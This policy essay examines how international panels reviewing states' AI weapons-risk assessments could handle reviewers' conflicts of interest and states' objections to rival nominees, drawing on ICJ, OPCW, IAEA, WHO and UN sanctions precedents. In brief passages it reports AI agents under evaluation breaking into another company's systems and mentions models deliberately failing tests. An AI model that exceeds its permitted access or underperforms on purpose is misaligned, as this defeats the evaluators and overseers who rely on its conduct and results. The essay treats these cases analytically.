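In some ways, technical reviewers have less room than judges to favour their own side. Many of the things a reviewer checks have a right answer, whereas disputes that reach the ICJ often have respectable legal arguments on both sides. A statistician who wants to help their own country cannot make a small trial precise, and a colleague can redo the calculation in an afternoon. The four exceptions at the ICJ also suggest that appointees will go against their own side when everyone else finds the answer clear.

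Deciding what level of risk the test results imply is more like judging, so the court figures are probably a better guide to that step. Reviewers also write their findings, which lets them show bias in more ways, and less visibly, than a vote does. A reviewer who wants to help a government can do so without calling a bad assessment sound, by describing a missing threat as "an area for future work", moving a damaging result to an annex, or arguing for "limited" where a colleague wrote "inadequate". These choices would be harder to count than the votes Ma and Guo counted.

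A review team also lacks one of the court's safeguards against bias. An ICJ case has two sides, and Ma and Guo point out that two biased judges can cancel each other out on a bench of 15 to 17. A review examines only one state, so no opposing state appoints a member to offset a reviewer who favours the state under review.

Suppose a team of five decides by majority whether the evidence supports a state's conclusion, and each member is as likely to vote yes as no. If one member is replaced by someone who always votes yes, the chance of a favourable finding rises from 50% to 69%. On a court of 15, the same change raises it to only about 60%. Real reviewers don't vote at random, but one loyal member clearly matters more on a small team.

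### Company employees on the UN panel

Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments disagreed about how much influence states should have over the UN panel on AI, but that there was wide agreement on protecting it from large technology companies. Even so, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Oweke does not name them, but based on the United Nations biographies they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford.

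These four are citizens of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none counts as American under the nationality cap. They do not exceed the affiliation cap either, because each works for a different company. In principle, the two caps would allow all 40 members to work for American technology companies, as long as the members included at least 20 nationalities and worked for at least 20 companies.

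At least seven other members have founded, run or worked for a company, according to their biographies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing. Another is Andrei Neznamov, the Russian nominee. Digital Watch reported that Ukraine had raised a possible conflict of interest over him. Many of these ties would matter little in a general survey of AI, but some could matter a great deal in a review of one company's model.

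The UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. But it does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it does not say who should assess them or when a member must step aside. At the IPCC, Oweke notes, a meeting of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest rules. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and apply its rules themselves. The panel elects these leaders from among its members, so people with interests to declare also decide how strict the rules are.

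In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden complained that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not give the amounts or any conditions. The researchers objected that outsiders had to take the panel's independence on trust. They said the omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and that they did not doubt the integrity of its most prominent members.

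Their own article shows that a disclosure can be short and still let readers judge whether a tie matters. A note at the end discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The editors add that their publication, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

A more serious allegation came on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. The headline of the article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, also named OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation and should be treated with caution until others confirm it. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a salary from the company. The acknowledgement reported in the headline might mean only that somebody had declared an interest, not that the UN had admitted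 the interest affected a report.

The UN's general defence is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. It also says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. That answers one of the July questions, whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The three people who help with drafting belong to the secretariat but answer to the panel on content. Most of these protections guard against outside instructions. Only the disclosure rule addresses members' own interests, and the public cannot see how well it works.

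### One brief, read two ways

Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel had published a brief about OpenAI. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), pointed to neglected cybersecurity and questioned how developers train such agents. A panel that wanted to please OpenAI's backers would be unlikely to have chosen this subject.

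Three of the July critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), argued instead in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a company's failure as a technical fault in a model. They objected to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which in their view moved the blame from the people who built and deployed the system to the system itself. The brief does discuss legal liability and the company's choices, so this criticism is partly about emphasis, but a reviewer's stake might show in what they choose to emphasise.

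The press release did not mention any member stepping aside. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it, so at least three of the four company employees had a possible stake. There is no public evidence that any of them slanted the brief. The panel did not publish a list of who drafted it and who stayed out, which would have shown whether they took part.

Reviewers can have a professional stake in a result as well as a financial one. In July, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The panel and these members may both have chosen the subjects because they are important. Still, scientists who have spent years warning about a danger, or dismissing it, have something to lose if a review contradicts them. On a weapons-risk panel, the person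 who designed a test would have a similar interest in defending it. Declaration forms should therefore ask about tests that reviewers designed and public positions they have taken, as well as shares and salaries.

### What each remedy prevents

No single rule deals with every stake, and the usual remedies prevent different things.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public declarations | Hidden interests, because outsiders can spot omissions | Known interests that still affect judgement |
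| Confidential declarations | Assigning a reviewer in ignorance of a declared conflict | Outsiders having to trust whoever reads the forms |
| Recusal from one's own state's file | Reviewers judging their own government | Ties to companies and friendly states |
| Mixed teams | One interest controlling the finding | Interests that most of the team share |
| Non-renewable term | Reviewers courting whoever could reappoint them | Reviewers courting a future employer |

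Existing bodies differ in how much they publish about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics want the UN panel to publish each member's itemised declarations and to have a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.

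That seems right for a panel that surveys published research. A weapons-risk panel has a better reason for secrecy, because a form showing that a chemist at a named defence laboratory has large debts would help a foreign intelligence service. The panel could publish employers, grants and shareholdings by default, and keep sensitive details in a sealed annex that only a conflicts committee can read. The state under review should not see the annex, since it could use it to pressure a reviewer.

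Recusal does more than disclosure because it removes the reviewer from the decision. The UN climate convention already bars reviewers from reviewing their own country. An AI panel should also bar them from reviewing any state that employs or funds them, and any assessment of a model made by a company in which they have an interest or by one of its competitors. Recused reviewers should not see drafts or discuss the case with the team.

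Under this wider rule, the civil servant on leave and the professor with a ministry grant could still review most other countries. The AI company employee could review almost none, because a national assessment would probably cover several of the leading models, and each would belong to either the employer or a competitor. It would be more honest to keep current employees of these companies off review teams than to appoint them and have them step aside almost every time.

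Recusal cannot deal with the pattern that Dyevre found, since barring everyone from a friendly country would leave some reviews without a team. Mixing reviewers from different political camps is more practical. In the team of five with one member who always says yes, replacing a neutral member with one who always says no returns the chance of a favourable finding to 50%, but leaves only three people weighing the evidence. A panel should therefore look for people with mild and different leanings instead of pairing opposing loyalists. It should also check who funds them, because five reviewers of different nationalities are not a mixed team if they share a donor.

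Limiting reviewers to a single term removes one reason to please whoever appointed them. The gap between ad hoc and permanent judges is weak support for this, since permanent judges do not owe their seat in a case to one of the parties. The panel would lose experienced people sooner, so a five-year term would be better than a three-year one. Reviewers might still hope for a job at a company whose model they have judged. A one-year ban on accepting such a job would help, though the panel might have to pay more to recruit people.

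### Experts as witnesses

Strict independence rules can exclude many of the people who know the subject. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) recommended that the UN panel's central committee consist of experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". Judging by their biographies, at least ten of the 40 people the UN later appointed would have failed that test. So would the many members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board who have military employers.

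Excluding people from government laboratories and AI companies would weaken a weapons-risk panel more than a general one, because it depends on them more. Without them, the panel might consist mostly of professors who know the published research well but have never tested an unreleased model.

This is a strong objection to banning everyone with a tie from the panel, but a much weaker one to rules that keep people from deciding particular cases, because they could still be witnesses, like the officials who wrote the assessment. A company engineer could answer written questions, such as how long it would take to remove a model's safeguards. The team could put the same question to an engineer at a competing company. If both say an attacker could do it in a day, the team can be fairly confident, since at least one of them had a reason to say otherwise.

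Witnesses can slant their answers, and reviewers who have never worked at an AI company may not know what to ask. Former employees could fill part of this gap as reviewers. Many organisations make people wait before judging a former employer, but a two-year wait would leave an AI engineer's knowledge badly out of date. It would be better to make the wait short, perhaps six months, require former employees to sell their shares, and bar them from reviewing their old company's models. They may still feel loyal to old colleagues, or resent them, so a team should not have more than one person from the same company.

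Sometimes every specialist will have a conflict of interest. For example, the only three people who understand a particular route to a nerve agent may all have helped the state under review with its assessment. The conflicts committee could then let one of them advise the team on the chemistry, and require the published finding to explain the exception. The other reviewers would write the conclusion and should state how much of it depends on that specialist's advice.

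## Whether rival states would accept each other's nominees

Suppose the United States let an international panel review its weapons-risk assessments, and China nominated a biologist to it. American officials might have to decide whether to accept the biologist as one of 40 members, as one of the five people who read the American assessments, or as chair. They could accept the biologist as a member without agreeing to either of the other roles.

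A government could sensibly accept a rival's citizen as panel chair but keep that person off the team reviewing its own assessment, because the two roles carry different risks. Members of the team reviewing the American assessment, for example, would read its secrets and help write the finding, while panel members who do not work on it would learn none of them. A chair might see no secrets at all, but could set the agenda and influence which disagreements reach the final report.

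The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long separated hiring inspectors from assigning them to a task, which its rules on inspectors call "designation". An inspector does not lose their job when a state refuses them.

Americans and Chinese already serve together on expert bodies, including the UN panel on AI and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' working group on AI. In October 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose 26 people from more than 700 applicants for an advisory group on the origins of new pathogens. The group had members from both countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. But in July China had rejected WHO's plan for more research there, and having a Chinese member on the group did not oblige China to let the group in.

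There is less evidence about chairs. The terms of reference for that group, in WHO (2021), allow a member only one term as chair, which limits how long any country's citizen can hold the post. Rivals could also appoint two co-chairs, though either could then hold up a report that needed both signatures.

### Objections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons stores, so states had to settle in advance which foreigners they would admit. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the procedure in its *General Rules of Verification*. The secretariat first sends each member state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of the proposed inspectors. The state acknowledges the list immediately and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it in writing, after which it is taken to have accepted the rest.

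A state may also object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, and it need not give a reason. The objection takes effect 30 days after the secretariat receives it. But once the secretariat has notified the state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone named on the team.

For example, suppose a state acknowledges the list on 1 March and does not object, so the inspectors are accepted on 31 March. On 10 May it objects to one of them, with effect from 9 June. If the secretariat announces an inspection on 20 May and names that inspector, the state still has to let the inspector in.

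A refusal applies only to places under the refusing state's control, and the secretariat can propose replacements. Each state must accept enough inspectors to allow for availability and rotation. If the Director-General thinks refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The procedure does not define "enough" or specify what the Council should do.

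Counting silence as acceptance suits rival states. An American official might never sign a letter welcoming a Chinese weapons scientist, but could let the deadline for objecting pass. Allowing states to refuse a nominee without giving reasons also spares both governments a public quarrel over whether someone is a spy. But a state can also use that right to refuse a reviewer simply for being good at finding mistakes.

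The ban on late removals would be less effective for an AI panel. Chemical inspectors can arrive at short notice, so a state may not have time to remove inspectors it dislikes from its list. But a government that submits a weapons-risk assessment knows when the review is coming and could object to the toughest reviewers two months before it. An AI panel should close the objection period well before each submission, perhaps six months, and reopen it only if new facts emerge about a reviewer.

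Some files contain more than one state's secrets. An American assessment might rely on British intelligence, and the British government would want a say in who read it. The Convention similarly requires both states to have accepted the inspectors when one state owns a facility on the other's territory. If each state accepts 80% of a roster and they choose independently, 64% of the names remain after two states and 51% after three. If each ally's material were in a separate annex, a reviewer whom one ally rejected could still work on the rest of the case.

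The Convention is stricter when one state accuses another of cheating and asks for a "challenge inspection". Under the rules in FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, no citizen of either state may join the team. The accuser may send an observer, who can stay in contact with the accuser's embassy throughout. The accused state can turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal.

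An AI panel could let a rival state send an observer, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. The observer would watch how the team works but would not read the secret files. It is hard to know how well this would work, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

### Iran's inspectors

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its rule gives the inspected state more control. Under *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), the agency must obtain Iran's consent to each inspector. Iran may object at any time, and the article on inspectors makes no exception for inspections the agency has already announced. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the agency's Board of Governors for "appropriate action". The model agreement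 reproduced by FAS has nearly the same wording, so Iran's terms were standard.

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), having recently done the same to another. The inspectors had special knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce material for a bomb. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the withdrawal removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for the country. He called the step "formally permitted" but "disproportionate and unprecedented".

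Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear programme, said the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas". Davenport (2023) reported in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* that the Board took no action in November.

The Board called on Iran to reverse the decision in June 2024, but Eslami replied that Iran's position would not change. That November, during a visit by Grossi, Iran gave preliminary agreement to consider four other experienced inspectors. The Board passed another critical resolution a week later, and in December Iran refused all four, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In its letter, Iran said developments before the Board's session had compromised the two sides' efforts. Iran therefore seems to have refused the inspectors more because of the resolution than because of who they were.

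In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran defended its withdrawal of approval for some IAEA inspectors as a sovereign right, exercised in response to "political action" by three European states on the agency's Board. It argued that it could not reasonably be expected to have full confidence in those states' inspectors, and that the agency still had 125 inspectors in its Iran office. Iran also cited agency figures showing 493 inspections in the country in 2024, so the withdrawal did not stop inspections.

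Grossi and Iran could both be right about the numbers, because they were counting different things. A hundred inspectors who can check seals and records may not replace a handful who know how an enrichment plant works. Similarly, a state could accept 30 AI reviewers and refuse the only three who can tell when a model is deliberately failing a test. An AI panel should therefore require each state to accept a minimum number of reviewers in every speciality as well as in total.

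Iran has some reason to distrust European inspectors, because international judges often divide along the same lines as their home states. But a state that can exclude inspectors from every country that votes against it can limit the team to inspectors from friendly countries.

Inspections later broke down for much bigger reasons. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By June 2026 the agency had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

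In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Grossi asked the Council in October for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November he told the Board that Bushehr was still the only site the agency had inspected in the last quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). The Iranian case is good evidence of how a state can use a right of objection. But since no choice of inspectors would have prevented the bombing, the case is poor evidence that using this right leads to a complete loss of access.

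States can also keep someone out without any right of objection. In September 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Eslami, planned to address an IAEA meeting in Vienna, but the United States opposed exempting him from UN sanctions, and Iran said Austria had revoked his visa (Murphy, 2026, *Iran protests as US prevents its nuclear chief attending IAEA meeting*). Eslami is a senior official, not an inspector, but sanctions or visa delays could exclude a reviewer just as effectively. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk by requiring states to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years. An AI panel would need the same commitment from every country where it meets or reads files.

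### The team that went to Wuhan

In 2020 WHO needed China's permission to send scientists there to study how COVID-19 began. The terms of reference in WHO (2020), dated 31 July, describe WHO as setting up the international team "together with the Government of China". WHO and Chinese experts had drafted the terms jointly, according to *WHO advance team to China concludes their mission* (National Health Commission of China, 2020).

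WHO announced ten foreign members that November. Five came from European countries, including Britain and Russia, and one each came from Japan, Vietnam, Qatar, Australia and the United States. WHO chose them and settled the final list in consultation with China, as McCarthy reported in *WHO names line-up for international team looking into coronavirus origins*. PBS reported that the Chinese government approved the group only after months of diplomatic wrangling, during which WHO's head complained publicly about delays.

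China admitted an American, Peter Daszak, at a time of very poor relations with Washington, but he was not the American government's choice. Katherine Eban reported in *The Lab-Leak Theory*, a 2021 article in Vanity Fair, that Washington had put forward three government experts and that WHO picked none of them. Daszak's organisation had worked with and helped to fund the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of suspicions about a leak. China's acceptance of him is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an American official. His selection also did little to reassure Americans who already distrusted the study.

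The study in China ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, according to the annexes in WHO (2021). It began more than five months after the date on the terms, and by then the foreign side had grown to 17 people, working with 17 Chinese scientists. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign side, said their report would be a "consensus document", according to China Daily's *WHO affirms independence of Wuhan mission*.

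The need for consensus may have mattered more than the choice of foreign members. Ben Embarek later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention a laboratory leak only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. Even fully independent foreign members would have had to negotiate the report's wording on a leak. If the state under review supplies half the team and the report needs everyone's agreement, a right to object to the other half gives that state little extra power.

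### Experts for UN sanctions panels

The UN Security Council uses panels of experts to report on who is breaking its sanctions. The Secretary-General appoints the experts, but the names first go to a committee of all 15 Council members. The committee works by consensus, so any member can stop an appointment by placing a "hold" on it.

In 2021 Russia held up the appointment of experts to the panel on the Central African Republic, reportedly complaining that the list lacked geographic balance. The complaint may have had some merit, but Russia also had a good reason to want the panel empty, because it had recently accused Russian military instructors in the country of abuses. Selectors who neglect geographic balance give a hostile state a respectable excuse for blocking their nominees.

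A hold does more damage than an objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it keeps the expert off the panel altogether.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran's nuclear safeguards agreement | UN sanctions panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | The state to be inspected | The state to be inspected | Any of the 15 Council members |
| What an objection does | Bars the inspector from that state | Bars the inspector from that state | Stops the appointment |
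| Latest point for an objection | Before notice of an inspection | No limit in the article on inspectors | Before the appointment |
| Who deals with repeated refusals | Executive Council | Board of Governors | The same committee |

A slate is also less likely to be approved when more states can object. Suppose each of the 15 members has a 2% chance of blocking any given candidate, independently of the others. The chance that all five candidates on a slate get through is 0.98⁷⁵, or about 22%. If only one state could object, it would be 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

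Yet rivals served together on some of these panels. The panel on North Korea had American, Chinese and Russian members, and its reports sometimes dealt with violations by Chinese or Russian companies. In 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian violations.

Russia stopped the work of the UN panel on North Korea in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, without objecting to any individual. It had ended the panel on Mali with a veto the year before. An AI panel whose mandate needed regular renewal by consensus could be ended the same way, however carefully it handled objections to individuals.

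### Would the United States and China refuse each other's reviewers?

The argument that rival states would refuse each other's nominees is that secrets would leak, nominees would report to their own governments, and a state would lose very little by refusing them. It is strongest for nominees to the team that reads that state's own file.

The first premise is that a reviewer who reads the file could reveal its contents. A reviewer can remember the obstacles listed in a threat model without copying a page, and punishing a reviewer who disclosed them would not make them secret again.

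In a challenge inspection, the inspected state can limit what inspectors see by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain areas. Iran's safeguards agreement also allows the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on Iranian premises without taking it away. Similarly, the United States could let panel members read an AI assessment in an American reading room with no phones or printers.

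But these protections only partly address the premise. Operators of a chemical plant can cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, because inspectors do not need to see it. In a weapons-risk assessment, the secret material is often the evidence reviewers need. If officials black out the step at which a model's advice fails, the reviewer cannot judge whether it fails there. The premise therefore holds for much of the threat model and for the test questions, but not for the sample sizes and statistical methods, which a Chinese statistician could check without learning anything about weapons.

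The second premise is that a nominee would tell their own government what they had seen. Requiring members to serve in a personal capacity offers little protection, because nobody can easily monitor what they tell officials in Beijing or Washington. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Americans with security clearances have to report many of their foreign contacts. These duties might prevent even an honest reviewer from either country from promising complete confidentiality.

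A rival's expert is arguably worth inviting because they will report some of what they find to their own government. If a Chinese expert tells Beijing that the American tests were serious, Chinese officials may believe it more readily than if a Brazilian expert said so. The expert needs to pass on only that judgement, not the details behind it. The panel could let the expert send home a short statement agreed with the host, such as whether the tests matched the threat model. This would reduce the temptation to say more, but it would not stop an expert who was working as a spy.

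The third premise is that a state can refuse a rival's reviewer without serious consequences. Iran's experience supports this. It refused a few IAEA inspectors in 2023, and the agency's Board took no action at its next meeting. Iran faced a referral to the Security Council three years later, but that was over its wider failure to comply, so it is hard to count as a consequence of refusing the inspectors.

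A panel could make refusal less attractive by making access reciprocal. Suppose each government values seeing the other's assessment at 3 points and puts the harm of showing its own at 2. If each decides separately whether to show its assessment, each does better by refusing, because it avoids the 2-point harm whatever the other does. Both then refuse and gain nothing. If the rules allow only mutual access or none, each government gains a net 1 point by accepting and nothing by refusing.

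The rule stops working once the harm exceeds the benefit. If showing a file does 4 points of harm, each government loses a point by accepting the other's nominee and will refuse. The United States and China might well judge the harm to be that high for their best models, particularly the government that thinks it is ahead. Reciprocity seems more promising for older models and for the unclassified parts of an assessment.

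Neither the United States nor China appears to have said whether it would accept the other's nominees. American statements mostly reject the institution, and one official has raised concerns about the possible influence of authoritarian regimes. Those concerns would certainly apply to a Chinese government nominee reviewing an American assessment. They would less clearly apply to a Chinese professor reviewing South Korea's assessment. The United States also helped pay for work on AI by an OPCW group that included a Chinese member.

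The United States also strongly supports inspection in other countries. In the joint statement that Murphy reported, it and three European governments complained that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. This does not contradict the American position on AI, because Iran has a treaty obligation to admit inspectors and no such treaty covers American AI models. But American officials evidently see value in letting outsiders inspect a rival.

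China's statements are warmer, though its record is mixed. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), the official chronicle of the COVID-19 study, lists meetings China held with foreign scientists, including a video conference with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that WHO's experts had requested. It appeared about two months after Beijing rejected WHO's plan for the study's next stage. China's ambassador to the OPCW has praised the organization's work on AI but argued that the team that assigns blame for chemical attacks exceeds its mandate. Beijing seems comfortable with joint scientific study, but much less so with outsiders who can reach a conclusion it dislikes.

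Both governments would therefore probably tolerate each other's citizens on a large panel and, perhaps more reluctantly, on teams reviewing third countries. Each would very likely refuse to show its most secret material to the other's government nominee. A Chinese expert could still help by writing questions for a reviewer from a country both sides trust. That reviewer would read the American file and report whether each question had a satisfactory answer. China would have to trust the reviewer's report, but it would learn more than if its expert had no part in the review.

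### Striking names or naming one each

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to submit assessments to the same three-person team. A neutral secretariat offers seven candidates and scores their ability out of ten. Both governments know which way each candidate leans.

| Candidate | Ability | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A |
| 2 | 9 | B |
| 3 | 8 | A |
| 4 | 8 | B |
| 5 | 7 | A, slightly |
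| 6 | 7 | B, slightly |
| 7 | 4 | Neither |

People often gain experience of weapons or advanced AI by working for a government or company, so the strongest candidates lean toward one side and only the weakest are neutral.

Under one method, each state strikes two names. A removes candidates 2 and 4, and B removes 1 and 3, because an able opponent can do the most harm. Candidates 5, 6 and 7 form the team, with an average ability of 6. The strikes remove the four most able candidates, but nobody left has a strong loyalty to either state.

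Under the other method, each state names one reviewer and the two states agree on the third. State A names candidate 1, state B names candidate 2, and they can agree only on candidate 7. The team's average ability rises to 7.3, but the team may be worse. If the finding needs two votes and the two members loyal to their states disagree, the deciding vote goes to candidate 7, the least able person on the list.

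If two states can each strike *k* names, the secretariat needs a list of at least 2*k* + *m* names to be sure of filling *m* seats. In this example, that is 2 × 2 + 3, or seven. If each state had three strikes, only candidate 7 would be left, and two seats would stay empty.

A competence test would remove candidate 7 before the striking began. If each state then struck two names, only candidates 5 and 6 would remain for three seats. The secretariat could find another qualified person or allow each state only one strike. With one strike each, A would remove candidate 2 and B would remove candidate 1. The secretariat could then choose candidates 5 and 6 and either 3 or 4. This team's average ability would be 7.3, the same as that of the team with two loyalists, and its members' loyalties would be milder, but one state would have to accept a third member less friendly to it.

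Having each state name one reviewer is less work for the secretariat but easier to sabotage. A state that expects a bad finding can delay its own choice or reject every possible third member. The arbitration rules in Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA provide a remedy. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. If either side has named nobody within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have elected nobody within another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the place. Any decision needs two of the three votes.

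The two deadlines add up to about 60 days, plus the time the President takes to choose. That is slow when a developer may replace an AI model within months, so an AI panel could allow ten days for each step. The outside appointer should choose from people who have passed the competence test. In the example, the third member could then be candidate 5 or 6. Either would be better than candidate 7, though one side would have some reason to feel cheated.

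Both methods need two sides, but a state that submits its assessment alone has no rival to strike names or choose a reviewer. Letting any hostile government fill that role would bring every dispute between the two into the review. The secretariat could act as the other side, as the IAEA does in its agreement with Iran. For rivals that have agreed to be reviewed together, a tested list with one strike each seems better, provided the list has enough good people whom neither government will insist on removing.
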